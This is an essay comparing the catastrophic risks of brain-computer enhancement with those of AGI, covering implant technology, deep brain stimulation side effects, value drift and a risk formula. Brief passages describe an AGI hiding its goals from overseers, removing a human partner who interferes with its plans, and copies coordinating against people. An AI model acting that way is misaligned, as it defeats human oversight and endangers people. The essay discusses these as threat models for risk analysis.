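# Comparing the Catastrophic Risks of Brain-Computer Enhancement and Artificial General Intelligence

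## The two technologies and where the comparison comes from

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or both. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds humans across nearly all mental work. Many researchers think AGI could cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some people hope to counter that danger by making humans smarter, for instance with brain implants. This is usually called enhancement, which means raising a healthy person's mental abilities above their normal level rather than restoring a lost function.

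A person with greatly enhanced thinking could do far more harm than anyone can now, so brain-computer enhancement might carry the same kind of danger it is meant to reduce. It is hard to judge which danger is greater because nobody has yet observed either a strongly augmented human or a superhuman AGI.

### How a brain-computer interface works

Neurons communicate by brief electrical pulses. An electrode right next to a neuron can pick up its individual pulses, while one farther away picks up the combined signal of many cells. Xing, Zhang and Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, distinguish devices that penetrate the brain tissue, those that lie on its surface and those that sit inside a vein. Penetrating electrodes get closest to single cells, but they can injure small blood vessels on the way in. A device in a vein does not penetrate the brain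 tissue, but patients in one trial of such a device took anti-clotting drugs for a year.

The recorded signal is useless until software has learned which brain activity corresponds to which intended sound or movement. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe an unusually complete working example. Their participant is a 45-year-old man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that attacks the nerve cells controlling movement. It has paralysed him and badly impaired his speech. Surgeons placed four 64-electrode arrays in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. When he tries to speak, a neural network converts the recorded activity into probabilities for the sounds of English, updated every 80 milliseconds. A language model then finds the most likely sequence of words from a vocabulary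 of more than 125,000, and the words appear on a screen. His brain signals shift slowly, so the software keeps recalibrating itself in the background. Separate decoders turn imagined hand movements into cursor motion and mouse clicks.

All of these systems read from the brain by decoding attempts to speak or move. The language model also supplies part of each sentence, using patterns in which English words follow one another to resolve ambiguities in the neural signal.

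Devices can also write to the brain, by passing small currents into it through electrodes so that the person feels or sees something. Xing and colleagues summarise a study that followed five people for between two and ten years, during which they received more than 170 million pulses. In the participant with the longest follow-up, stimulation still produced sensations of touch after ten years. On 53 occasions across the group, a sensation outlasted the stimulation, usually by less than ten seconds and once by about nine and a half minutes. None of these sensations was painful. The current needed to produce a sensation rose gradually over the years, with large differences between electrodes. Sessions were intermittent and closely monitored, so the results do not establish that continuous stimulation is safe. Writing to the brain currently means producing something like a feeling of touch on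 the hand, which is very far from placing a fact or a skill in someone's memory.

### What implants do in late 2026

The best-known device is the N1 implant from Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016. According to Neuralink, the implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, which a surgical robot inserts. In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed the company to begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage trial whose results can support an application to sell a device. *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026) reports more than 30 participants so far and notes that the implant remains investigational. Seven people received the implant in London between October and December 2025, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*.

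China has gone further towards ordinary medical use. In March 2026, its regulator approved an implant made by Neuracle. Chu (2026), in *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology*, calls it the first invasive BCI system cleared for clinical use anywhere. The device uses brain signals to drive an air-powered glove, which lets people with certain spinal cord injuries in the neck grasp objects. Doctors had written 12 commercial prescriptions for it by November, according to *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (2026), an article on the Chinese trade site 科技区角. The article also reports that about 120 people in China have had an implant for more than a month and still have it. For comparison, it cites ten patients as of November 2025 for Synchron, an American company whose device sits in a vein.

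Worldwide counts of people with implanted brain-computer interfaces vary with the criteria used. Xing and colleagues cite one review that found 67 implanted participants in long-term trials between 1998 and 2023, and another, with looser criteria, that found 214 patients. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, a systematic review restricted to movement-related implants, identified 80. Adding the recent Chinese and Neuralink patients to any of these counts gives a few hundred people at most, many of whom have only a short record of use.

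These implants restore lost functions but do not raise intelligence. *Recent applications of neural interfaces in musculoskeletal disorders* lists current trials with goals such as walking, cursor control, communication and stable blood pressure, all for people who have lost them. The man whom Card and colleagues studied used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, with no researcher present, and kept a full-time job. He communicated at an average of 56 words a minute and rated 92% of his sentences as at least mostly correct. That is a great improvement for him, but healthy people speak at about 150 words a minute without surgery, and nothing in the study suggests that he reasons or remembers better than he did before.

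According to Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, Neuralink plans to go beyond restoration and explore voluntary implants for cognitive or physical enhancement once it has shown consistent safety in patients. The current trials will not test enhancement.

### Where AI stands

AGI, by contrast, is software. It requires no patient or surgery, and its developers try to make its range of abilities as wide as they can. The strongest AI systems of late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. More than a billion people use AI in some form. People disagree about how much is still missing before a system exceeds humans across the board. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about AI, is unwilling to rule out an AI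 more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. Even given that wide range, the feared form of AI is much closer to present systems than an augmented genius is to a patient moving a cursor through a brain-computer interface.

### Yudkowsky's question

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), a writer and researcher on AI risk, compared the two technologies in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, his chapter for the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Section 11, "AI versus human intelligence enhancement", discusses the view of someone who is nervous about AI and would prefer that humanity face the challenge of superintelligence by scanning individual humans into computers, neuron by neuron, and upgrading them slowly until they are superintelligent themselves.

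Yudkowsky insisted on asking whether the proposal is possible before asking whether it is desirable. On the first question, he thought AI would probably arrive sooner. On the second, he warned that a brain pushed far outside its natural design might not stay sane. He also argued that raising an average person to the level of a clever one would add nothing new, since one could simply recruit people who are already clever. Only a mind beyond the best living humans would change humanity's position, and such a mind would be a global danger if it went wrong.

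He did "not assign strong confidence" to the claim that safe AI is easier than augmentation, or that it is safer. He granted that a kind human starts with all the moral complexity that an AI's designers would have to supply. But designers can in principle build safety margins into an AI, while natural selection built no such margins into the brain. He wrote that he might switch jobs if someone found an augmentation technique that was easier, safer and strong enough to matter.

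Yudkowsky was uncertain, but he had considered both fields at the start of his career and chosen AI, mainly because he did not expect powerful enhancement in time. He would not rely on augmented humans to solve the problem, because that plan fails if they arrive late. His main example, scanning a person into a computer, requires a machine that can run an entire brain, whereas a brain implant leaves the biological brain still working in place. His doubts about computing power therefore do not apply to BCIs, though his worry about sanity may.

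Most of the debate's vocabulary also comes from Yudkowsky. His earlier monograph, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, used "Friendly" for a benevolent AI. Correspondingly, an unfriendly mind is one whose aims would be disastrous for humanity if pursued, even if it hates no one. In a much-repeated line from the 2008 chapter, he wrote that "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", but that it could use your atoms for something else. People can also be unfriendly, through malice, indifference or derangement. Using the word for both sides keeps the comparison from assuming at the outset that a human mind is safe.

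### Would an implant make anyone superintelligent?

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-edited the 2008 volume, doubted that BCIs would get that far, though in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) he allowed that other kinds of biological enhancement might produce a weak form of superintelligence. He had three objections to implants, some stronger than others.

One was medical. Implants can cause infection and bleeding, and Bostrom cited a study in which Parkinson's patients with deep brain stimulators did worse than controls on verbal fluency, attention and memory. Healthy people would want a very large benefit before accepting these risks. But a deep brain stimulator is a different device from a BCI and is implanted in a different place, and Xing and colleagues treat its cognitive effects as related evidence, not as an established risk of BCIs. The harms recorded for BCIs themselves are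 milder. Between 2004 and 2021, the BrainGate programme, which tests penetrating electrodes, logged 68 device-related adverse events in 14 people. Six of the events were serious, and about half were irritation or other changes of the skin around the connector. Still, results from 14 severely disabled volunteers are a poor guide to what healthy customers would tolerate.

His second objection was that a healthy person already has an excellent connection to computers without an implant. The retina sends nearly 10 million bits a second to a visual cortex that is highly adapted to interpreting them. This objection is convincing for information entering the brain, but less so for information leaving it, because speech and typing carry only a tiny fraction of that rate. A good implant might someday widen the output channel, but today's implants do not, and the cursor in the study by Card and colleagues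 transmits only about 2.9 bits a second.

The third objection seems the hardest to answer. Even with unlimited bandwidth between brain and computer, a person would still think at the speed of the brain, unless the implant also took over the work of understanding the incoming information. That work involves nearly the whole brain, so the implant would have to do what nearly the whole brain does, which would make it an AGI, and an AGI doesn't need to be implanted in anyone. One reply is that a brain and a machine together may outperform either alone for a while, as teams of humans and chess programs once did, and that the brain's share of the work could shrink gradually. But this reply concedes that the machine would eventually do nearly all of the thinking.

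Musk draws the opposite conclusion from much the same facts. He has long presented Neuralink as a way for people to keep pace with AI, reasoning that humans who communicate with machines by voice and hand will fall hopelessly behind. Vance reports in *The Merge*, a *LIFE* magazine cover story about Neuralink's first patient, that Musk expects humans and machines to become one. Musk's timetables deserve some caution. According to Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Secretive Brain Tech Company Debuts a Sophisticated Neural Implant*, he spoke at the company's 2019 unveiling of a human implant as early as the following year, but Neuralink's tests in people began in January 2024.

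If Musk is right that the bottleneck is the connection between the brain and the computer, better electrodes could make people much more capable. Bostrom believes the bottleneck is the brain itself, which would mean that better electrodes will mostly make computers more convenient to use. Implants would then be too weak to produce a dangerous genius, but also too weak to provide the promised protection by producing one who could keep an AGI in check.

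### Risk and ignorance

In the strict sense, risk means that the possible outcomes are known and their probabilities come from counting past cases or from a well-tested theory. For example, an insurer with records of a million houses can say roughly how many will burn next year, though not which ones. Ignorance means that the evidence does not support definite probabilities, and that some outcomes may not have occurred to anyone.

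*Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* places AI outside the first category by contrasting it with asteroid strikes and accidents in physics experiments. Statistics on asteroid strikes can be used to calculate a small annual probability, and precise, confirmed physical models can rule out an accident or put a tiny upper limit on its chance. There are no such statistics or models for catastrophes caused by AI, or for those caused by augmented humans. BrainGate participants had 68 device-related events over 12,203 days of follow-up, or about one for every 180 days that a participant spent with an implant. This is a rough, usable rate for the medical hazards of one device, but it can't be used to estimate how often a greatly augmented person would turn against everyone else, because none of the 14 participants was greatly augmented.

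Some people still make confident judgements. MIRI's researchers, for example, expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. Their judgement may rest on good arguments and may be right, but it is not a frequency calculated from past cases. Someone who rejects one step of the argument will reach a quite different probability, and there are no past cases to settle the disagreement. People also can only assign probabilities to outcomes they have thought of, and they could easily overlook some of the ways that minds cleverer than any so far might behave.

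Yudkowsky held that the lack of statistics makes AI catastrophes "more worrisome, not less". This is right as a warning against complacency, since nobody can show that the probability is small. But the lack of statistics does not show that the probability is large. Nor does it justify ranking AI above enhancement, because there are no statistics on catastrophes caused by augmented humans either.

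## Deciding exactly what to compare

Someone who calls AGI a more serious danger than brain-computer enhancement could mean that it would do more harm if it failed, that it is more likely to fail once it exists, or that it adds more total risk by a certain date. The total risk also depends on whether the technology exists by that date, so one of these claims can be true while another is false.

Which technology is riskier can depend on the date chosen and on whether the comparison assumes that both technologies exist. Suppose, using invented numbers, that strongly augmented humans have a 5% chance of existing by 2050 and a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe if they do, while AGI has an 80% chance of existing by then and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. Augmentation is three times as likely to cause a catastrophe once it exists, but it adds only 1.5 percentage points of risk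 by 2050, against 8 for AGI. If the date is 2100 and the chances of existence rise to 60% and 95%, the totals become 18% for augmentation and 9.5% for AGI. The order reverses even though neither technology has become safer or more dangerous. Severity matters too. If the worst augmented human would enslave humanity and the worst AGI would kill everyone, many people would call AGI worse whatever the percentages.

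Which meaning matters depends on the decision. A regulator deciding whether to allow enhancement implants needs the chance of failure once they exist, because approval would help bring them into existence. A foundation choosing which danger to spend money on before 2050 needs the total risk.

The comparison also depends on the threshold for catastrophe. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) calls a risk catastrophic if it might kill ten million people or more, and existential if it threatens human extinction. A war that killed twenty million people would be catastrophic but not existential, because humanity could recover. Dictators without any augmentation have already caused disasters of that size, so the lower threshold probably makes augmented humans look worse relative to AGI.

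### How capable, and how many

One can ask whether an enhanced human or an AGI of the same ability would be safer, or compare the two technologies at the levels they are likely to reach by a given date. Assuming equal ability isolates the difference between a human mind and a machine mind. At present, the likely levels are very unequal. A 2026 series of posts on the forum LessWrong, which argues for using implants to make AI safety researchers cleverer, estimates that this would take a few hundred million connections to the brain, hundreds of thousands of times as many as Neuralink's implant provides.

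These two standards are easy to mix by accident. An advocate may assume very powerful implants when describing how augmented people would keep AGI in check, then assume feeble ones when someone asks whether those people could be dangerous. An advocate who counts an ability as a benefit should also count it as a risk.

Comparing the two at "equal ability" also requires choosing a level of ability. The goal in the LessWrong series is people three to six standard deviations beyond the most capable humans alive, at the kinds of thinking that matter for averting disaster. In *The Artilect War*, the computer scientist Hugo de Garis describes "artilects", or artificial intellects, with trillions of trillions of times the mental capacity of a human. Comparing those augmented humans with de Garis's machines would decide the result in advance, because the machines are so much more capable.

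Two equally intelligent minds may have unequal power. As Sotala and Yampolskiy point out, an AGI no more intelligent than a person could copy itself, its copies might coordinate better than people do, and an AGI that merely thought twice as fast as a person would win any contest with a time limit. A fairer comparison would be between everything the augmented people could do together in a year and everything the AGI's copies could do in the same time.

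The comparison also depends on how many people receive the enhancement. In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) ask whose brain to scan into a computer first. They expect uploads to become superintelligent quickly, which makes the choice of the first brain very important. The same reasoning applies to implants if the first strongly augmented person would be far more capable than everyone else.

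Another possibility is to enhance a selected group. niplav's *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* considers a small group the most likely outcome of any attempt to make some humans superintelligent. Screening a small group is feasible, and its members can watch one another, but they would hold a great deal of power. The LessWrong series gives about a 30% chance that an implanted group of ten could carry out a "pivotal act", a decisive step that averts the danger from AI, if engineers first solve the hardware problems. A group capable of that could presumably also do many things that nobody else wanted.

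Commercial demand suggests that access to enhancement would be open. Olson (2026), in *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price*, reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's effort to build superintelligent AI, wants to put off having children until Neuralink or something like it can augment their intelligence. If many parents felt the same way, there would soon be a population of augmented people whom nobody had selected.

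The more augmented people there are, the more likely it is that at least one becomes dangerous. If each independently had a one in a thousand chance of becoming dangerous, the chance of at least one dangerous member would be about 1% in a group of ten and about 63% in a population of a thousand. However, a dangerous member of the larger population would face hundreds of others of similar ability, whereas a lone augmented human would have no equals. These figures also assume that the risks are independent. A faulty software update could reach all thousand implants at once, leaving no unaffected equals to resist, and copies of a single AGI would likewise share its flaws. Counting minds could also become difficult if several brains were linked as closely as the two hemispheres of one, a possibility Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss.

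### Three designs for an implant

"Brain-computer enhancement" covers devices that would fail in quite different ways. The simplest would replace the keyboard and screen, giving a person faster access to an AI assistant that remains a separate program. According to niplav, most proposals for "merging" with AI are of this kind, and a person typing could probably do the same things more slowly. The gain is therefore a constant factor. If an implant makes someone twice as good at supervising an AI, the advantage disappears when the AI becomes twice as capable.

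A worse problem arises once the AI is better than the person at most of the work, because the person then slows the pair down. If the AI also has different aims, it has a reason to get rid of a partner who can interfere with its plans. niplav assumes an AI that single-mindedly maximises some goal, so the argument is weaker for a system that doesn't. In either case the main danger comes from the AI, and the implant adds another way it could reach the person.

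A more ambitious device would extend working memory, the small store of items that a person can hold in mind at once. niplav gives the example of going from about seven items to about eleven. The LessWrong series proposes a mechanism based on a theory that the brain uses rhythmic waves to mark which patterns of activity belong together. When someone imagines running through a wood with a dog, the patterns for the dog, the running and the sunlight in the trees would share a rhythm. A device could detect these waves and find the pattern they mark, without having to identify what the pattern represents. It could then gently stimulate that pattern again later, while the brain's own waves marked other patterns.

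The gain may be smaller than it sounds. The series' author calculates that the number of items a person could address in this way grows only in proportion to the time allowed for reading them, by about six per tenth of a second. The person would therefore have to look up extra items rather than have them immediately in mind. The author is only about 30% confident that this kind of extension would be extremely productive on its own. The device would store and replay the person's thoughts without supplying any aims or plans, so a disaster would have to start with the person or with someone who tampered with the device.

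The third design would add simulated brain tissue. Engineers would train an AI model to send the brain the signals that many extra neurons would have sent if they had grown there naturally. The existing brain circuits would supply something like an error signal, indicating how the model's output should have differed, and the model would adjust itself as living tissue does when it learns. Software has practical advantages over grafting real neurons, which the series' author expects would probably just cause seizures. Engineers could rewire the simulated neurons or undo a bad change, although they could not undo what the living brain had learned from it in the meantime.

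Nobody can yet build a device that uses simulated brain tissue to do part of a person's thinking. The model would need the rule by which neurons learn from their neighbours, and neuroscientists do not agree on what that rule is. The series' author also concedes that simulated tissue carries more risk of value drift than extending working memory does. Value drift is a change in what a mind cares about that it would not have endorsed beforehand. A device that does part of the person's thinking has many more ways to cause such a change than one that only stores thoughts.

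### When a hybrid is in effect an AGI

A hybrid is a brain and an AI system coupled so closely that they act as one agent. As the machine does more of the thinking, it becomes less clear that the hybrid is still an augmented human. One objection to comparing brain-computer enhancement with AGI is that any powerful hybrid would in effect be an AGI with a small piece of brain attached.

De Garis estimated that the brain processes about 10^16 bits per second, by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 10,000 connections each and ten signals a second. He estimated 10^40 bits per second for a handheld machine that stored one bit on each atom. If someone added such a machine to their brain, living tissue would do about one part in 10^24 of the processing. De Garis expected the opponents of artilects to see "little difference between an advanced Cyborg and an artilect".

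Kurzweil (2001) agreed in *Response to Stephen Hawking* that a hybrid brain would end up "99.999…% nonbiological", a point he credited to the roboticist Hans Moravec. He thought that connecting brains to computers would let people keep pace with AI for only a couple of extra decades. This did not alarm him, and he still recommended doing it, because he saw machine intelligence as derived from human intelligence and believed people could shape it to reflect human values.

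Processing power is a poor measure of who is in charge, which weakens the calculation. De Garis noted that the best supercomputers of his day came close to his figure for the brain but were still far from intelligent by human standards. His forecast of one bit per atom by about 2020 has not come true. But the objection doesn't depend on his numbers. Shulman (2023), in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, argues that AI research keeps improving the machine half while the brain stays much the same, which turns human-AI cyborgs into "basically AI systems".

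Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that it depends on how one augments the brain. An extension with the same basic architecture as the brain, integrated gradually, might leave a person roughly human-like, with their original values. Programs very unlike a brain could substantially change how the original brain worked, and even smaller differences might lead to "cyborg values" that ordinary humans do not share. This seems right, but the comparison depends on where the hybrid's aims come from, and a large machine share does not by itself mean that they come from the machine.

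But their reply shows only that a human-like hybrid is possible, and competition might work against it. They say that anyone whose brain was still partly biological would be held back by the slowness of that part. They also report Bostrom's speculation that people who handed over their skills to external modules could outcompete those who refused. A hybrid might therefore start out human-like and stop being so after a series of profitable upgrades.

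One can classify a hybrid by asking what the machine would do if the brain were silenced and the machine left on. If the machine would keep making plans and acting on them across most kinds of work, it is an AGI, and its dangers count as AGI risks even though a person is attached to it. If it would stop or produce only noise, the hybrid is an augmented human. A machine that could not plan alone might still change what the person wants, but that would be value drift in an augmented human and would count as an enhancement risk.

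This test does not depend on how the arrangement feels to the person, because an AI could feel like part of someone and still pursue different goals. niplav quotes the blogger Tim Urban, who reported Musk's hope for an AI layer that feels like part of oneself, as the limbic system (a set of brain structures involved in emotion and drives) already does. niplav observes that the comparison is poor because the limbic system is not a planner that is cleverer than the rest of the brain and has different goals.

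A memory extender would stop working when its user's brain did, so the user is an augmented human. The man with ALS whom Card and colleagues studied is also an augmented human, because the language model in his speech implant helps to choose words but has no input when he is not trying to speak. An AI assistant capable of planning would keep working without its user, so the two together are a person plus an AI.

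Simulated tissue is the hard case. One post in the LessWrong series, *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, proposes that the model convert its results back into biological activity every few layers (stages of processing in a neural network). This is meant to increase a person's abilities while preserving their insight into their own thinking. A long train of thought would then have to keep passing through living brain tissue, and would presumably break down if brain activity stopped. But these conversions would also slow the model down, and a later version might drop them, so engineers would have to repeat the test after each major upgrade.

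### Risk as a product of three chances

For either technology, one can break down the chance of a catastrophe by a given date as follows:

**Risk = B × U × N**

B is the chance that the technology reaches dangerous capability by a given date. U is the chance that it then turns unfriendly or serves unfriendly people. N is the chance that nobody stops it before the catastrophe. U × N compares the risks of the technologies once they exist, while B × U × N gives the total risk by that date.

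In the invented example, B for AGI by 2050 was 80%, and the 10% was U multiplied by N. That 10% could come from a U of 50% and an N of 20%, or the other way round, but each case would need different evidence to support it. U depends on how minds acquire and keep their aims, and N depends on things like monitoring, speed and the strength of the defenders.

Each chance is conditional on the earlier events, so U assumes that B has happened, and N assumes that both have. The share of dangerous people in the general population is a poor estimate of U for augmented humans, because U concerns people whose thinking a device has greatly changed, and the change itself may have made some of them dangerous. Similarly, the record of police against ordinary criminals is weak evidence about N, because the opponent would be more capable than any the police have faced and might have been hiding its intentions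 for years. Sotala and Yampolskiy suggest that AGIs could conceal their goals far better than humans can. Someone who estimated the three chances separately, with average cases in mind, would probably get too small a product. If the estimates are properly conditional, multiplying them is valid even when the three events are closely connected.

The formula leaves out severity because severity calls for a moral judgement. Two people could agree on all three probabilities and still disagree about whether permanent tyranny is nearly as bad as extinction. If they multiplied severity into a single score, that disagreement would look like a disagreement about probabilities.

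The formula also misses some disasters. De Garis predicted a war, with billions dead, between people who wanted to build artilects and people determined to prevent it. The opponents would strike before any artilect or cyborg had harmed anyone, so deaths in such a war would not fall under U. We also can't always calculate the two products separately. Cleverer people would be better at solving problems, but as Sotala and Yampolskiy note, they would also find it easier to develop dangerous technologies, and AGI could be one of them. The value of B for AGI may therefore depend on how far enhancement has already gone.

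## How an augmented human could become dangerous

An augmented human could turn unfriendly, the event that U measures, in several ways. The enhancement could drive the person mad, or gradually change what they care about. It could go to someone who was already malevolent, or whom power then corrupts. The implant's own software could also learn to work against its user. (Outsiders might take over an implant too, but that depends more on security than on the user's mind.)

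Someone too confused to plan could hurt people nearby but could hardly threaten humanity, so in each case the faults that matter most are those that leave the enhanced ability largely intact.

### Pushing the brain outside its range

Yudkowsky warned in 2008 that augmenting the brain could threaten a person's sanity, because its parts evolved to work together within narrow limits and there was no selection pressure to make it easy to upgrade. He pointed out that merely changing the balance of neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between neurons, can trigger schizophrenia.

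Billions of people have lived with human brains, but only under the conditions those people met, so their experience does not show that the brain's design is robust to a strong enhancement. Such an enhancement creates new conditions, and a second one has to work in a brain that the first has already altered. Some kinds of madness also take time to show, so a person could seem well after each step and still be heading for a breakdown.

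Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who advocates making people more intelligent, discusses a related argument called "Algernon's law" in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024). It holds that if evolution could have made some change to the brain and didn't, the change probably harmed reproduction or made no difference to it. An easy route to greater intelligence should therefore have a hidden drawback. The law only partly applies to implants, because evolution had no metal, wires or electric power. Some of the drawbacks may also be harmless now. For example, a brain that used more energy would have been a burden when food was scarce, but would hardly matter to someone with plenty to eat. However, evolution provides no evidence about the side effects of a device that does something evolution never could.

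Those side effects could be subtler than madness. IAI's *The hidden risks of Neuralink* warns that improving memory might impair decision-making and that increasing focus might reduce creativity. A person with a superb memory and slightly worse judgement would still pass most tests of sanity.

*Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, the LessWrong post that proposes simulated brain tissue, predicts that most mental breakdowns under self-modification would be debilitating. Someone who can no longer change their mind, for example, gets worse at nearly everything. If so, many augmented humans who became deranged would be too impaired to pose a threat. The exceptions would be people with a narrow fault, such as a fixed belief that everyone is conspiring against them, who could still plan brilliantly.

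### What deep brain stimulation does to patients

Nobody has used an implant to make a healthy person much more intelligent, so the nearest evidence comes from deep brain stimulation. To treat Parkinson's disease, surgeons usually place the electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure that helps hold back an action while a person decides. A generator under the skin sends more than 100 pulses a second through the electrodes, all day.

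The stimulation makes patients hastier. *Subthalamic control of impulsive actions* (Herz, Frank and colleagues, 2024) reviews three studies in which patients had to resist a tempting but wrong response, with the stimulation on and off. In two of the studies, stimulation produced more errors among the fastest responses but not among the slower ones. The third found a similar pattern, but it was not statistically significant. In other experiments, patients under stimulation failed to slow down when a choice called for caution.

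Impulse control disorders, such as compulsive gambling, binge eating or hypersexuality, usually become less common in such patients after surgery, although one would expect the opposite. *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium*, a guideline of the German Society of Neurology, cites a study that followed 217 patients. Of the 23 who had an impulse control disorder before surgery, 22 were free of it a year later. Eight patients, about 4% of the total, developed a new one.

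The likely explanation is that stimulation relieves the symptoms, so doctors can prescribe less medication. Parkinson's drugs boost the dopamine system, which is involved in reward, and can themselves cause compulsive behaviour. *Earlier Intervention with Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* gives figures from EARLYSTIM, a trial that randomly assigned 251 patients to stimulation plus drugs or to drugs alone. Over two years, the average dose fell by 39% in the stimulated group and rose by 21% in the other. The lower rate of disorders may therefore show only that stimulation harms self-control less than the drugs it replaces, not that it is harmless.

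Comparing the same patients with the current on and off avoids this problem. *Impulsivity and Compulsivity After Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Scherrer, Smith and colleagues, 2020) found that such comparisons give more mixed results than comparisons before and after surgery. Herz and colleagues note that switching the device off also worsens patients' general condition, which weakens the on-off comparisons.

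Individual patients also differ widely from the average. *Predictors of short-term impulsive and compulsive behaviour after subthalamic stimulation* assessed 55 patients before surgery and six months later. Impulsive and compulsive behaviour became clearly worse in 27% of them and clearly better in 29%. No one knows exactly how often new disorders appear. According to *Medications, Deep Brain Stimulation, and Other Factors Influencing Impulse Control Disorders*, 67% of centres in one research network had seen new cases after surgery, but only 13% used consistent, formal tests to look for them.

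The evidence on mania and personality comes mostly from small groups and single cases. *Emerging Interventions in Behavioral Addictions* describes six patients whose compulsive gambling stopped after stimulation, but two developed mania, which temporarily made the gambling worse. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* describes a 64-year-old man who, two days after his operation, attacked medical staff and his own family and tried to steal electric wires and bath towels. His aggression rose and fell with the strength of the current, and a moderate dose of an antipsychotic controlled it.

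Stimulation, or the surgery it requires, also seems to affect language. Pennings, Verwijk and colleagues (2026), in *Declining verbal fluency after DBS in Parkinson's disease*, asked 94 patients to list as many words as they could that began with given letters. The average score fell from 38.4 before surgery to 36.1 about six months afterward. Scores fell by more than chance variation would explain in 23 patients and rose by that much in 11. The study had no comparison group, so the disease could have caused the decline. But *Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease*, a meta-analysis, found that patients who had the surgery scored about half a standard deviation lower than those who had not when naming things in a category, such as animals.

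*Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation in the Subthalamic Nucleus on Neurocognitive Function*, a meta-analysis that compared stimulation with drug treatment, found a moderate loss of verbal fluency, a slight loss in learning and memory, and no clear change in other mental abilities. *Animal fluency in people with Parkinson's disease* notes that patients produce about as many words with the stimulation on as with it off. This suggests that the surgery itself may cause much of the loss, in which case a healthy person would risk that loss before an enhancement device had provided any benefit.

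Treated patients are a poor guide to how enhancement would affect healthy people. The patients have a degenerative brain disease and take drugs that alter behaviour. Their electrodes deliver the same pulses whatever they are thinking. The treatment suppresses faulty signals and is not meant to add abilities, so it can't show what happens to someone's character as their intelligence rises. A healthy brain might tolerate an implant better than a diseased one, but a strong enhancement would be a far larger intervention.

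The studies show that a small current in the wrong place can alter someone's restraint, mood and drive while leaving them able to act. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that the brain is easy to perturb. The studies offer much less support for the idea that an implant would produce a dangerous genius, because an urge to gamble or steal is very different from a coherent plan against humanity.

### When the person's wants change

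Value drift is harder to recognise than derangement because the person may reason well towards aims that their earlier self would have rejected. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes the best-documented example involving an electrode. A 48-year-old woman had an electrode in her right thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. She could adjust the current herself, and it gave her erotic sensations.

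Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the report's account of what followed. At the worst times she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic sore on the fingertip she turned the dial with, and she often tampered with the device to get a stronger current. Sometimes she begged others to limit her access to the device, but each time she soon demanded it back. In the last two years she also had frequent attacks of anxiety and was almost completely inactive. Portenoy and colleagues tested her during stimulation and found that her verbal abilities got worse while her visual and spatial abilities improved, the kind of trade-off IAI warns about.

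This is a single case, but animal experiments suggest that the mechanism is not unique to her. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* reports that rats will cross an electrified grid to reach a lever that stimulates a reward pathway, and may press it for a day or more until they collapse. In one unpublished account, macaques gripped the control so tightly that an experimenter could not pry it loose, and a mechanic had to pull it away with a motor from an aircraft's landing gear.

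A person who lies in bed turning a dial doesn't threaten humanity, so most cases of this kind would be tragedies only for the user. The danger would come from someone who wanted the stimulation just as badly but could still plan. The woman tampered with her device and the macaques held on to theirs, but someone far cleverer might try to ensure that nobody could ever take the device away, and might treat everyone else as a possible obstacle.

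Asking users whether they enjoy the stimulation would not be enough to detect the problem. *Electrical self-stimulation of the brain in man*, a study of two patients, found that people will stimulate some brain regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

Losing empathy could be more dangerous than compulsion because it need not impair a person in any other way. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* points out that most people already feel less empathy for those outside their own group and still function well. An augmented researcher who could adjust their own emotions might find other people's distress distracting and turn down their empathy a little in order to work. The next reduction would be easier to accept because they would have less empathy to hold them back. *Technology will destroy human nature* imagines a similar slide towards permanent bliss, in which each small change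 to the brain makes the next one more attractive.

The woman with the electrode noticed that something was wrong and asked for help, but a person who had gradually stopped caring about others might not think anything was wrong.

No patient is known to have lost their empathy this way. The nearest common effect is apathy. *Treatment of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease and Implications for Underlying Pathophysiology* cites a meta-analysis in which apathy increased after stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus, even after accounting for the reduction in medication. Apathetic people care less about things in general, so they would also be less motivated to seize power.

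The risk of drift also depends on the method of enhancement. Benson-Tilsen considers it much higher for a brain simulated on a computer than for methods that modify a living one. Much of what people value depends on structures beneath the cortex, which he expects to be especially hard to model accurately. BCIs implanted in the cortex have the advantage of leaving those structures in place, but a device that gave its user control over deeper areas would lose that advantage.

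### Enhancing someone who is already dangerous

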